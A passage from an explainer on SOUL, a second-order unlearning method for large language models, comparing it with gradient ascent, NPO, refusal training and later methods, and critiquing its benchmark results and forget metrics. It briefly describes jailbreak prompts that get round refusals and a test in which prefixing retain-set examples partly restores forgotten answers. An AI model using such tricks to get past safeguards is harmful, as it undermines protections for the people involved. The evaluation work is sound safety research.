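# SOUL: second-order optimization for unlearning in large language models

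## What it means to make a language model unlearn

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove a chosen ability or the influence of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. SOUL (Second-Order UnLearning; Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an unlearning method for large language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps existing unlearning objectives but replaces the optimizer, the procedure that turns an objective into changes to the model's weights. How much this replacement matters depends partly on what a developer wants to remove and why.

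### Why developers want models to forget

Language models memorize parts of their training text, and can repeat a person's social security number or a passage from a novel. Privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. Lee, Huang and colleagues point out in *MUSE* (2024) that these requests keep coming, and that under the EU's 30-day limit, a developer who has just finished with one may have to start on the next a month later. Copyright is another reason to remove data, since authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI over the use of their work.

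The third reason for unlearning is to remove abilities more than documents. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aim to remove knowledge that would help someone mount a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous questions, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. A model that lacks the knowledge can reveal little even when such a prompt works. Li and colleagues concede that defenders need much of the same knowledge, and suggest that developers keep an unrestricted copy for approved users.

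How success is judged differs between these cases. For a deletion request, the standard is the retrained model, which is trained on everything except the forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed. The remaining data is called the retain set. For hazardous knowledge such as virology, nobody can list every document the model learned it from, so the practical test is whether the model can still answer questions about it.

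Retraining would fully satisfy a deletion request, but few have the computing power to do it. In *Second-Order Information Matters*, Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024) cite 82,432 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, more than nine years on a single one, for training LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards. Repeating only the fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) of a 125-million-parameter model on medical records took them about 16 hours, while the simplest unlearning method took four seconds.

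Researchers mostly use three public benchmarks to compare unlearning methods that need less compute than retraining. For the first, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. The 10% forget set covers 20 authors and 400 pairs. Because these authors do not exist, fine-tuning on TOFU is a model's only source of facts about them, and anyone can produce the retrained model by fine-tuning on the other 90%. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field.

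According to Li and colleagues, WMDP has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which serve as a proxy for knowledge too sensitive to publish. The questions are used only to test the model. The text to forget is a separate collection of papers from those fields, and the retain set is usually Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup.

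MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests six properties, including whether the model still recites the text, whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data, and whether the model still works after a series of unlearning requests.

### Four ways to write the objective

Most unlearning methods for language models solve one problem. Write θ for the model's weights, F for a forget loss that falls as the model forgets, and R for a retain loss that falls as it does well on the retain set. The developer then looks for weights that

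minimize F(θ) + λR(θ),

where λ sets how heavily the retain set counts. R is usually the ordinary training loss, the average of −log p, with p the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The methods differ mainly in F.

**Gradient ascent (GA)** is the simplest. It sets λ to zero and uses

F(θ) = average of log p over the forget set,

which is the training loss with its sign flipped. If training lowered −log p on these examples, raising it again should roughly undo the training.

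Log p has no lower bound. It is −2.3 at p = 0.1 and −13.8 at one in a million, so the optimizer keeps changing the weights long after the answer has gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a toy classifier to show why this does so much damage. The push on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, so it is close to zero while the model is sure of the answer and strongest once the model has forgotten it, which is the reverse of what one would like. Because the same weights also carry grammar and everything else the model can do, general performance drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. On TOFU's 1% forget set, GA came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then got worse.

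Lee and colleagues saw the same thing on real text. Their original model scored 55.2 on questions about the news articles it was supposed to keep. After one epoch (one pass through the forget set) of GA, it scored 0 on those questions and 0 on questions about the articles it was supposed to forget. The retrained model, which had never read the articles to be forgotten, still scored 33.1 on questions about them, because some answers can be guessed. GA had therefore removed more than the model's knowledge of those articles.

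**Gradient difference (GradDiff)** keeps the same F and adds the retain loss with λ above zero. Maini and colleagues weight the two terms equally. Adding the retain loss helps, but the forget term still has no lower bound. In MUSE, GradDiff kept 27.3 of the original 55.2 points on news and only 10.7 of 66.9 on books.

**Preference optimization (PO)** gives up on pushing the old answer down and trains the model to give a refusal:

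F(θ) = average of −log p(refusal) over the forget-set questions.

Maini and colleagues wrote 100 variants of "I do not know the answer" for this purpose. Both terms are now ordinary training losses that cannot fall below zero, so minimizing them doesn't push the weights toward infinity. PO takes its name, a little misleadingly, from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Maini and colleagues also tried DPO and found it unstable. PO's weakness is that it lowers the old answer's probability only indirectly, by making a refusal more likely. Zhang and colleagues also report that the refusals spread, and that models trained this way tend to say they don't know the answers to commonsense questions.

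**Negative preference optimization (NPO)**, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, starts from DPO and drops the preferred answer, leaving only the rejected one. With p₀ for the probability that the original model gave to the answer, and β for a positive constant,

F(θ) = average of (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ).

This cannot fall below zero. Its gradient, the direction and strength of its push on the weights, is GA's gradient for each example multiplied by

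W = 2pᵝ / (pᵝ + p₀ᵝ).

At the start p equals p₀ and W is 1, so NPO begins exactly as GA does. As the answer becomes unlikely, W shrinks:

| p/p₀ | GA | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |

The brake in the last column, which uses the setting in MUSE, is stronger than it looks, because p is the probability of a whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a fifty-token answer, the ratio falls to 10⁻¹⁰ if each token becomes about 37% less likely. As β approaches zero, the brake disappears and NPO becomes GA.

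Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. In their experiments on TOFU's 10% forget set, only NPO with a retain term passed the benchmark's statistical comparison with the retrained model while preserving most general performance.

Models can still collapse under NPO. In MUSE, NPO without a retain term also drove the score on retained material to 0 within one epoch, on both news and books. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the gradients of the two losses and finds that NPO's gentler updates remove the targeted data less strongly than GA's.

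### The loss and the optimizer

All four formulas define which weights are better than others, but not how to find them. The optimizer determines how the weights are updated, and in principle one can pair any loss with any optimizer.

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight moves a little. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This keeps weights with consistently large gradients from taking consistently large steps. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Both are first-order methods because the only slope information they use is the gradient.

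A second-order method also uses curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. For example, a loss of 50a² + ½b², where a and b are weights, has slopes of 100 and 1 at the point a = 1, b = 1, and its curvatures are also 100 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent brings a to its best value in one step but moves b only a hundredth of the way, and any rate above 0.02 makes a diverge. Newton's method divides each slope by its curvature, which gives a step of 1 in both directions and reaches the minimum immediately. AdamW also evens out such differences, though more roughly, so experiments are needed to tell whether a second-order method does better.

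With many weights, the curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. Gu and colleagues calculate that computing the Hessian for one layer of about 39 million weights in the smallest GPT-2 would take more than 10¹⁵ operations. Every second-order method for language models therefore approximates it. SOUL uses Sophia, an optimizer that estimates only the Hessian's diagonal, which has one curvature per weight.

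The loss and the optimizer are separate choices, but they interact. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is scale-invariant, so multiplying the whole loss by ten leaves the size of the steps unchanged. AdamW can therefore undo part of the slowdown that NPO gets from its weight W. If W falls to 0.18 for every forget-set answer at once, AdamW's running averages adjust and the steps grow back towards their old size. The balance between examples stays the same, as does the balance between the forget and retain terms, but without a retain term there is less to limit how far the model drifts. The proof that NPO drifts slowly assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Lee and colleagues ran NPO with AdamW. This may partly explain why NPO collapsed in MUSE, although their experiments do not isolate the optimizer's effect.

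### Who proposed SOUL, and was it first?

Jinghan Jia, Sijia Liu and six co-authors, from Michigan State University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, posted SOUL as a preprint in April 2024. They presented it that November in Miami at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. In the abstract, they call the effect of optimizer choice on language-model unlearning "unexplored" and say they demonstrate its significance "for the first time".

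Maini and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues compared many losses between them, but all three groups used AdamW with the same learning rate and batch size.

Gu and colleagues posted their own second-order method in March 2024, about six weeks before the SOUL paper, which does not cite it. One of their two algorithms, Fisher Removal, multiplies the forget-set gradient that GA uses by an estimate of the inverse Hessian, which they compute from the remaining data in small blocks along the diagonal. They tested it on GPT-Neo and OPT models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In their trial on medical records, a GPT-Neo model had memorized 16 samples. GA left 8 of them and Fisher Removal left 4, but Fisher Removal took about 26 minutes instead of four seconds. The two were nearly level at keeping the model accurate, with average ranks of 4.08 for Fisher Removal and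 4.17 for GA among five methods on GPT-Neo. That is weaker than the consistent superiority their abstract reports.

Jia and colleagues were not the first to use curvature in language-model unlearning, and the idea had been applied to small models several years earlier. But Gu and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the optimizer, because their curvature estimate includes information about the remaining data that GA never receives. Jia and colleagues ran GradDiff, PO and NPO with AdamW and then with Sophia, so they varied the optimizer separately from the unlearning method. Their claim to be first holds for that comparison but is too broad for second-order unlearning in general.

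## How SOUL updates the model's weights

Jia and colleagues arrived at a second-order optimizer through influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a fitted model would change without some of its data. Influence unlearning uses that estimate to update the weights once. SOUL instead updates them in many small steps with Sophia, a second-order optimizer. This extension to many steps is based on an analogy, not on the derivation that supports the single update.

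### From influence functions to Newton's method

Suppose a model has N training examples, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be its loss on example i. Each example has a coefficient cᵢ, and θ(c) denotes the weights that minimize the sum of cᵢℓᵢ(θ) over all examples. Setting every coefficient to 1 gives the original model's weights, θ₀, and changing only the forget-set coefficients to 0 gives the retrained model's weights. The aim is to estimate the retrained weights from θ₀.

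The first step is a Taylor expansion, which treats the path between the two models as a straight line. Each forget-set coefficient changes by −1, so

retrained weights − θ₀ ≈ −(sum over the forget set of dθ/dcⱼ),

where dθ/dcⱼ is the rate at which the best weights move as cⱼ changes.

The implicit function theorem supplies that rate. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero as cⱼ changes. Changing cⱼ alters the total gradient directly, by ∇ℓⱼ, and also indirectly, because the weights move. These two effects must cancel:

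∇ℓⱼ + H · dθ/dcⱼ = 0, so dθ/dcⱼ = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ,

where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. Putting this into the expansion gives the influence-unlearning formula:

θ_new = θ₀ + H⁻¹g_F,

with g_F the sum of the forget-set gradients at θ₀. (The SOUL paper's version averages the Hessian over all N examples but sums the gradients, which makes the step N times too large. A learning rate can absorb a constant like that.)

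For example, suppose a model with one weight, θ, is fit to nine 1s and one 11, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each number x. The best weight is the mean, 2. To forget the 11, the update divides its gradient at θ = 2, which is −9, by the summed curvature, 10, and adds the result to the weight. The new weight is 1.1, while retraining on the nine remaining numbers would give exactly 1. The estimate covers nine-tenths of the distance from 2 to 1 because the Hessian still includes the forgotten example. If half the numbers had to be forgotten, the estimate would cover only half the distance to the retrained weight.

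The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the forget set is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. These assumptions all fit language models poorly, and nobody can compute the full inverse Hessian for billions of weights. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting approximations have limited influence unlearning to small models and vision tasks.

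They then notice that the formula looks like a step of Newton's method, θ ← θ − ηH⁻¹g, where η is the learning rate and the formula's plus sign has become a minus. Newton's method normally repeats its step, recomputing the gradient and the curvature each time, so they expect repeating the influence step to correct the errors of taking it once. They test this by experiment but don't prove it.

Repeating the step does follow from the derivation if each step goes down the retain loss. Because the total gradient is zero at θ₀, the forget-set gradient there is exactly the opposite of the retain-set gradient, so the first step up the forget loss is the same as a step down the retain loss. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines Newton unlearning as repeated steps down the retain loss. In the example with ten numbers, still dividing by 10, these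 steps take the weight from 2 to 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001, and it converges to the retrained value.

SOUL with GradDiff also keeps increasing the forget loss. In the example, repeating only the upward step takes the weight from 2 to 1.1, 0.11 and −0.98. The second step passes the retrained value of 1, and each later step moves further from it. The retain term pulls the weight back, but not to 1. With λ = 2, which Jia and colleagues use for SOUL with GradDiff on TOFU, the combined loss in this example is lowest at −9, and a better optimizer would reach −9 sooner. The influence derivation justifies the direction of SOUL's first step but gives no reason to think that later steps approach the retrained model.

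### Sophia and Algorithm 1

Jia and colleagues use the optimizer Sophia to keep the computation for repeated steps manageable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) designed it for pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a language model. On GPT-2 models of up to 770 million weights, it reached the same loss as AdamW in about half the steps.

Sophia keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient g and h for the curvature estimate ĥ:

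m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ

θ ← θ − η · clip(m / max(γh, ε), 1)

The last line applies a Newton step to each weight separately, with two safeguards. The floor ε keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero, and clip(z, 1) limits z to between −1 and 1, so no weight can move by more than η in one step. The constant γ sets how often this cap applies, and a capped step depends only on the sign of m. Liu and colleagues use the cap because curvature estimates are noisy and go out of date, and because an ordinary Newton step can climb towards a maximum or settle at a saddle point when curvature is negative.

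SOUL's Algorithm 1 starts from the original model with m and h set to zero. At each step, it computes the gradient of the unlearning loss, updates m, estimates the Hessian's diagonal, updates h, and changes the weights. It uses the update above for retain data (descent mode) and replaces the minus sign in the last line with a plus for forget data (ascent mode).

SOUL needs a separate ascent mode because GA flips the sign of the training loss, which changes the gradient to −g and the Hessian to −H. A literal Newton step on that loss divides the gradient by the Hessian, so the minus signs cancel and the model moves down the training loss, learning the forget set better. SOUL has to flip the gradient while keeping the curvature positive, as the influence formula does.

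The pseudocode is less clear about how the modes combine. It computes one gradient from the whole GradDiff loss, which already contains the minus sign, and then lists two updates with opposite signs. Adding the step for the whole loss, instead of subtracting it, would reverse the retain term too. Since Jia and colleagues tune λ, which weighs the two terms within one loss, the most likely reading is a single descent step on the combined loss, where the minus sign already turns descent into ascent for the forget term. The distinction matters because the optimizer caps the size of each weight's step. If it capped the forget and retain steps separately, many weights would receive two steps of equal size whatever the value of λ.

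SOUL contributes the Sophia optimizer to PO, which needs only descent mode because both of its terms are ordinary training losses. The influence derivation has little to do with this case, because PO never performs gradient ascent on the loss for the original answers.

### Three steps for a single weight

For GradDiff on TOFU, Jia and colleagues set γ = 0.04, ε = 10⁻⁵ and η = 5 × 10⁻⁶. They go through 400 forget examples five times, one at a time, so there are at most 2,000 steps and no weight can move further than 0.01 in total. The size of each step depends on m and h:

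| Case | m | h | max(γh, ε) | Ratio | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by the floor | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Capped | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5, cut to 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Scaled by curvature | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 0.25 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first row, the curvature h is too small to affect the step, which is half of m, as in plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. In the second row, only the sign of m affects the step. Doubling h would not change the step in either of these rows, but it would halve the step in the last row, the only one where the step uses curvature as Newton's method does.

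### How often does curvature affect the step?

According to an appendix to the SOUL paper, the curvature estimate is the square of the gradient, updated at every step. This makes it possible to calculate how large a gradient must be before curvature affects the weight update.

If a weight's gradient stays at g, m settles at g and h at g². The divisor rises above its floor when 0.04g² exceeds 10⁻⁵, which means |g| is above about 0.016. The ratio is then g/(0.04g²) = 25/g, so the step stays capped until |g| exceeds 25. Every steady gradient with a magnitude between 10⁻⁵ and 25 therefore produces a step of the same size, 5 × 10⁻⁶.

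Gradients that keep changing sign partly cancel in m but not in h, so the cap is less likely to apply. If the sign is random at each step, m is typically about 0.23 times the size of g, and the threshold falls from 25 to about 6. Regardless of sign, curvature cannot affect the step while the typical gradient is below 0.016.

Few weights in a large model have gradients of that size. Liu and colleagues limit the length of the whole gradient vector to 1 in pre-training. A vector of that length, spread evenly over LLaMA-2-7B's 6.7 billion weights, gives each weight a gradient of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, close to SOUL's floor. Even with a length of 10, at most 400,000 weights, or 0.006% of the model, could have a gradient above 0.016. If SOUL's optimizer follows the published formula, almost all of its steps are either capped or limited by the floor.

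The released code may differ from the formula by a scaling factor. Liu and colleagues multiply the squared gradient by B, the number of examples in the batch, because averaging a gradient over more examples makes its square smaller. Their code passes B to the optimizer as a separate setting and counts every token as an example. No such factor appears in the README for Jia and colleagues' code. However, the copy of the Sophia code in LMFlow, a toolkit for fine-tuning language models, has a default γ of 0.04, the same value as in SOUL, and a default B of 5,120.

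If SOUL's code started from the same defaults, γ is effectively 205. The threshold then drops from 25 to about 0.005 for a steady gradient, and from 6 to about 0.001 for one whose sign is random. At a gradient length of 10, at most about 1% of the weights could be above the lower threshold. At a length of 100, this bound allows any share of the weights to be above it. The factor therefore makes curvature more relevant, but probably still leaves most steps capped or at the floor. This is an inference from published settings, which could be tested by counting the three kinds of step in an actual run.

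Liu and colleagues recommend such a count, and advise tuning γ until between 10% and 50% of the weights have updates below the cap. In their setup, this shows how many of the updates depend on curvature, because their floor is 10⁻¹² and hardly ever applies. SOUL's floor is ten million times higher, so a weight's update can stay below the cap simply because its gradient is tiny.

SOUL's squared gradient also may not measure curvature at all. Sophia samples labels from the model's own predictions and squares the gradient for those labels instead of the real ones. On average, this gives the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian whose diagonal entries are never negative. This equality fails for real labels. For example, a model that has memorized an answer has almost no gradient on it, however sharply the loss curves nearby.

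Drawing new labels requires an extra gradient computation, so Liu and colleagues do it only once every ten steps. SOUL updates its estimate at every step but runs barely slower than AdamW, which suggests that it squares the gradient it already has. If so, h is the same kind of average that AdamW keeps, but SOUL divides m by the average itself instead of its square root, with a floor and a cap. The two optimizers take nearly equal steps when gradients are steady, but when the gradients' signs are random, AdamW's steps shrink to about a quarter of their full size while SOUL's capped steps do not shrink. Some of the difference between the optimizers could therefore come from SOUL's larger steps on noisy weights rather than from curvature.

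### Why a more faithful Newton step fails

Newton's method assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, but trained networks violate this assumption, so a closer approximation to the method is not necessarily better. Bui and colleagues estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure the loss's curvature along particular directions, each usually involving many weights. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on TOFU, most eigenvalues were close to zero and some were negative. In a small image classifier, the number of directions with any curvature fell quickly during training.

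Near-zero curvatures make Newton steps very large. With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 10⁻⁶, the step is 10,000, far outside the region where the curvature estimate is accurate. If the curvature is negative, the step goes uphill. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature. A constant of 0.001 reduces the step to about 10, which is still far too long, and a much larger constant would slow progress.

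Bui and colleagues let the damping depend on the length of the step. Their method, CuReNU, chooses the step Δ that minimizes

g·Δ + ½Δ·HΔ + (L/6)‖Δ‖³,

where g and H belong to the retain loss and L is a bound on how fast the Hessian changes. The cubic term has the same effect as adding (L/2)‖Δ‖ to every curvature, so long steps receive heavy damping and short steps very little. In a direction with a slope of 0.01 and no curvature, setting L to 400, as they do for TOFU, gives a step of 0.007.

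They tested this on a classifier with 20,728 weights that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. The task was to forget one class:

| Method | Length of Newton step | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 91.2% | 0% |
| Newton, ignoring zero eigenvalues | 3,709 | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Newton, damping of 0.001 | 839 | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| CuReNU | 0.36 | 88.7% | 1.4% |
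| CuReNUS | 0.38 | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| Gradient descent on the retain loss | – | 90.1% | 84.7% |

Both ordinary Newton methods reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The last two rows compare optimizers on the same objective. CuReNUS and gradient descent both minimize the retain loss, but only CuReNUS forgot the class. Gradient descent's result depends on its learning rate, so tuning may explain part of the gap. A low retain loss also does not guarantee forgetting, since the original model has one too. Bui and colleagues describe matching the retrained model's loss as a necessary condition.

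CuReNU must store the entire Hessian, and it took 6,355 seconds on this small network, while retraining took 61 seconds. CuReNUS, its stochastic version, avoids storing the Hessian by using random batches and computing only the Hessian's product with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. This makes it usable on Llama-2 with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, here about 2.1 million.

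After five successive deletion requests on TOFU, the CuReNUS model's answers on the forget set scored 0.46 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.39 for the retrained model and 0.63 for the original. On the retain set it scored 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the retrained model. GA, GradDiff and NPO all fell to nearly zero on both sets. CuReNUS did less well against a membership attack, which tries to detect whether text was in the training data. The attack scored 99.9 out of 100 on the CuReNUS model and 87.8 on the retrained one. Bui and colleagues did not include SOUL as a baseline, so these results do not show which of the two second-order methods forgets better.

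SOUL avoids oversized steps more crudely, by capping the change to each weight. If the direction with a slope of 0.01 and no curvature lies along a single weight, SOUL's step is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a slope of 0.001 would give the same step. The cap keeps the model stable but discards the size of the gradient, and therefore the relative sizes of the changes that the influence formula gives.

The diagonal estimate also leaves out interactions between weights. If the loss is ½(a + b)², raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change it, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero. This flat direction can't be detected from the diagonal entries, which are both 1. Starting from a + b = 1, a full Newton step based on the diagonal alone lowers each weight by 1, so a + b overshoots the minimum at 0 and lands at −1. SOUL's learning rate prevents such a jump by keeping every step tiny, whether or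 not the curvature estimate is right.

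## How well SOUL forgets in the original experiments and a later re-test

In the original SOUL experiments, replacing AdamW with Sophia usually made models reproduce less of the forget set. The effect ranged from very large to none, depending on the loss and the task. Another group later re-ran the version with the largest effect and found that its answers were far from those of a retrained model, because it had forgotten too much.

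### The design of the comparison

Jia and colleagues compared the two optimizers on three tasks. On TOFU, they used LLaMA2-7B-chat and the 10% forget set. For copyright removal, they fine-tuned OPT-1.3B and LLaMA2-7B on the Harry Potter books and tried to remove 200 passages of up to 512 tokens. For detoxification, they used unmodified models and a forget set of 200 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. The retain set for the last two tasks was general web text.

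The SOUL paper tuned the learning rate and λ separately for each combination of loss and optimizer. This gives both optimizers a fair chance, but it also means the loss often changed along with the optimizer. The paper lists settings for 13 pairs of AdamW and Sophia runs. Only five pairs share the same settings, and none of those is on TOFU.

The SOUL paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so small differences could be noise. It also doesn't test a version of Sophia that keeps the cap on each step but drops the curvature estimate, so its results cannot show whether curvature helps.

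### Results on TOFU

Jia and colleagues count an answer as correct if a text-similarity model places it closer to the true answer than to the wrong versions in the dataset. ROUGE-L is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the language model's answer in the same order.

| Loss and optimizer | Forget accuracy | Forget ROUGE-L | Membership AUC | SOUL's forget score | Retain accuracy | Real-author accuracy |
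|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.25% | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 85.75% | 89% |
| GA, AdamW | 66.25% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 63.25% | 42% |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 72.75% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 76.50% | 71% |
| GradDiff, Sophia | 10.25% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 72.25% | 78% |
| PO, AdamW | 37.00% | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 82.75% | 90% |
| PO, Sophia | 28.75% | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 82.75% | 90% |
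| NPO, AdamW | 16.00% | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 80.75% | 85% |
| NPO, Sophia | 16.00% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 81.25% | 89% |

The difference between Sophia and AdamW is by far the largest with GradDiff. Both used the same learning rate, but λ was 2 for Sophia and 0.3 for AdamW. The higher λ gave the retain set more weight, which should have reduced forgetting under Sophia, so λ is unlikely to explain the result. But AdamW had barely started to forget, and it may have needed larger steps. With NPO, AdamW used four times that learning rate and reduced forget accuracy to 16%.

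The difference with PO is much smaller. With NPO, forget accuracy is the same for both optimizers, probably because it cannot usefully go any lower. TOFU pairs each correct answer with five wrong versions, so random choice would give about 17%. Sophia's gains with NPO are in ROUGE-L, membership inference and knowledge of real authors. Sophia did slightly worse on ROUGE-L for the retain set with all three losses, and the largest drop was from 0.91 to 0.81 with PO.

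One-shot influence unlearning left forget accuracy at 84.25%, almost where it started. This supports taking many steps instead of one, though AdamW takes many steps too. Runs with Sophia took slightly longer than runs with AdamW, at 30 to 35 minutes compared with 30 to 32. As a simple jailbreak, Jia and colleagues put a question and answer from the retain set before each forget-set question. Accuracy rose to 16% for GradDiff with Sophia and 20% for NPO with Sophia, compared with 25% for NPO with AdamW.

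### Harry Potter and toxic text

The other two tasks include pairs with identical settings, so they test the optimizer more cleanly. The Harry Potter scores below are BLEU, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between the model's output and the real continuation of a 300-token prompt. For toxicity, an automatic classifier scored answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Lower is better for both, and all results are for LLaMA2-7B.

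| Task and loss | Original | AdamW | Sophia | Same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GradDiff | 3.50 | 0.63 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Harry Potter, PO | 3.50 | 0.85 | 0.53 | No |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 3.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Toxicity, GradDiff | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.099 | Yes |
| Toxicity, PO | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.044 | No |

Sophia beats AdamW at unlearning Harry Potter with every loss, but AdamW had already removed most of the overlap with the books. The fine-tuned model's ROUGE-L was only 0.16 before unlearning, so it rarely recited the books and there was little to remove. On OPT-1.3B, switching from AdamW to Sophia lowered GradDiff's BLEU score from 2.82 to 1.35, while NPO reached zero with either optimizer.

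The abstract's claim that SOUL "consistently outperforms" first-order methods has several exceptions. GradDiff hardly reduced LLaMA2-7B's toxicity with either optimizer, and on a second set of prompts Sophia's score was slightly worse than the original model's (0.072 compared with 0.071). PO with Sophia did much better, but its λ was a tenth of AdamW's, so it put far less weight on the retain set. On Harry Potter, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on general benchmarks was slightly lower with Sophia for all three losses, by up to one percentage point. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was slightly better with Sophia.

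The utility gains on OPT-1.3B probably came from the retain-set training repairing damage caused by fine-tuning on Harry Potter. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.5 for the unmodified model, 59.3 after fine-tuning, and about 20 after unlearning with NPO.

### Two different forget scores

Both scores called "forget quality" start from TOFU's truth ratio. Maini and colleagues define it for each question as

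R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(correct answer)^(1/length),

where length is the number of tokens and the correct answer is a paraphrase of the one in the training data. For example, the correct answer might say that an author writes historical fiction, and a wrong one that she writes romance. R is low if the model favours the correct answer and close to 1 if it has no preference.

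TOFU forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and a retrained model on the forget set. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high score means the test found little evidence that the two models' truth ratios differ.

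Jia and colleagues calculate SOUL's forget score by comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with its ratios on the retain set, and report one minus the p-value. A high score means that the ratios differ between the two sets. The calculation doesn't use a retrained model.

A retrained model would do well on both measures. Maini and colleagues found a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared its forget-set and retain-set ratios, which would give it a SOUL score of 1.00. But any other model with a clear difference between the two sets would also score 1.00, including one that had forgotten far too much.

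Low values of SOUL's score are also hard to interpret. If the two sets have the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The original model's 0.36 and the 0.02 for GradDiff with AdamW are therefore both consistent with no difference. The PO scores of 0.72 and 0.92 correspond to p-values of 0.28 and 0.08, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. PO teaches the model to refuse, which does not necessarily change whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to a wrong one.

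### How a model can forget too much

A retrained model makes up a fluent answer when asked about an author who wasn't in its training data. One such model answered "horror" when asked about the genre of an author who writes about geology. Its ROUGE-L on the forget set is about 0.4, because even a wrong answer repeats the author's name and much of the question's wording.

SOUL's 0.02 with GradDiff is far below that. In Jia and colleagues' examples, this model answers forget-set questions with a row of curly brackets. With NPO, Sophia produces a string of codes for Cyrillic letters and AdamW produces rows of quotation marks. The damage can also spread to the retain set. When asked to name a writer from Baku, GradDiff with Sophia begins a normal sentence but breaks off into brackets halfway through "Azerbaijan". Only PO with Sophia reliably gives a sensible refusal in these examples.

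The membership-inference results have a similar problem. The attack uses the least likely tokens in a text, because text from the training data usually contains fewer very unlikely ones. Its AUC is the chance that a random forget-set example looks more like training data than a random example from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

Jia and colleagues treat lower values as better, so they count 0.22 as a success. But an attacker who knows that unlearning makes forgotten text look unusually unlikely can reverse the rule and be right 78% of the time, about as often as with the original model (0.79).

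The ideal AUC may not be exactly 0.5, because the outside examples are questions about real authors and world facts, which the model may find easier than questions about invented people even if it never saw either. The natural standard is the retrained model's AUC, which Jia and colleagues do not report.

How much gibberish output matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. Someone who wants to stop a model from reciting a novel may accept it, but for a deletion request it is an error because the model has forgotten too much.

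### K-FADE and the re-run of SOUL

In February 2026, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, mostly from the University of Toronto, tested SOUL against a retrained model in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. The paper proposes K-FADE, a rival second-order method that takes a few large steps instead of thousands of tiny ones.

K-FADE looks for the weight change that raises the forget-set loss most for a given change in the model's output on the retain set. It measures the latter by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. For a small weight change Δ, the divergence is about ½Δ·GΔ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retain set. The best direction is then G⁻¹g, with g the gradient of the forget loss. Each step is

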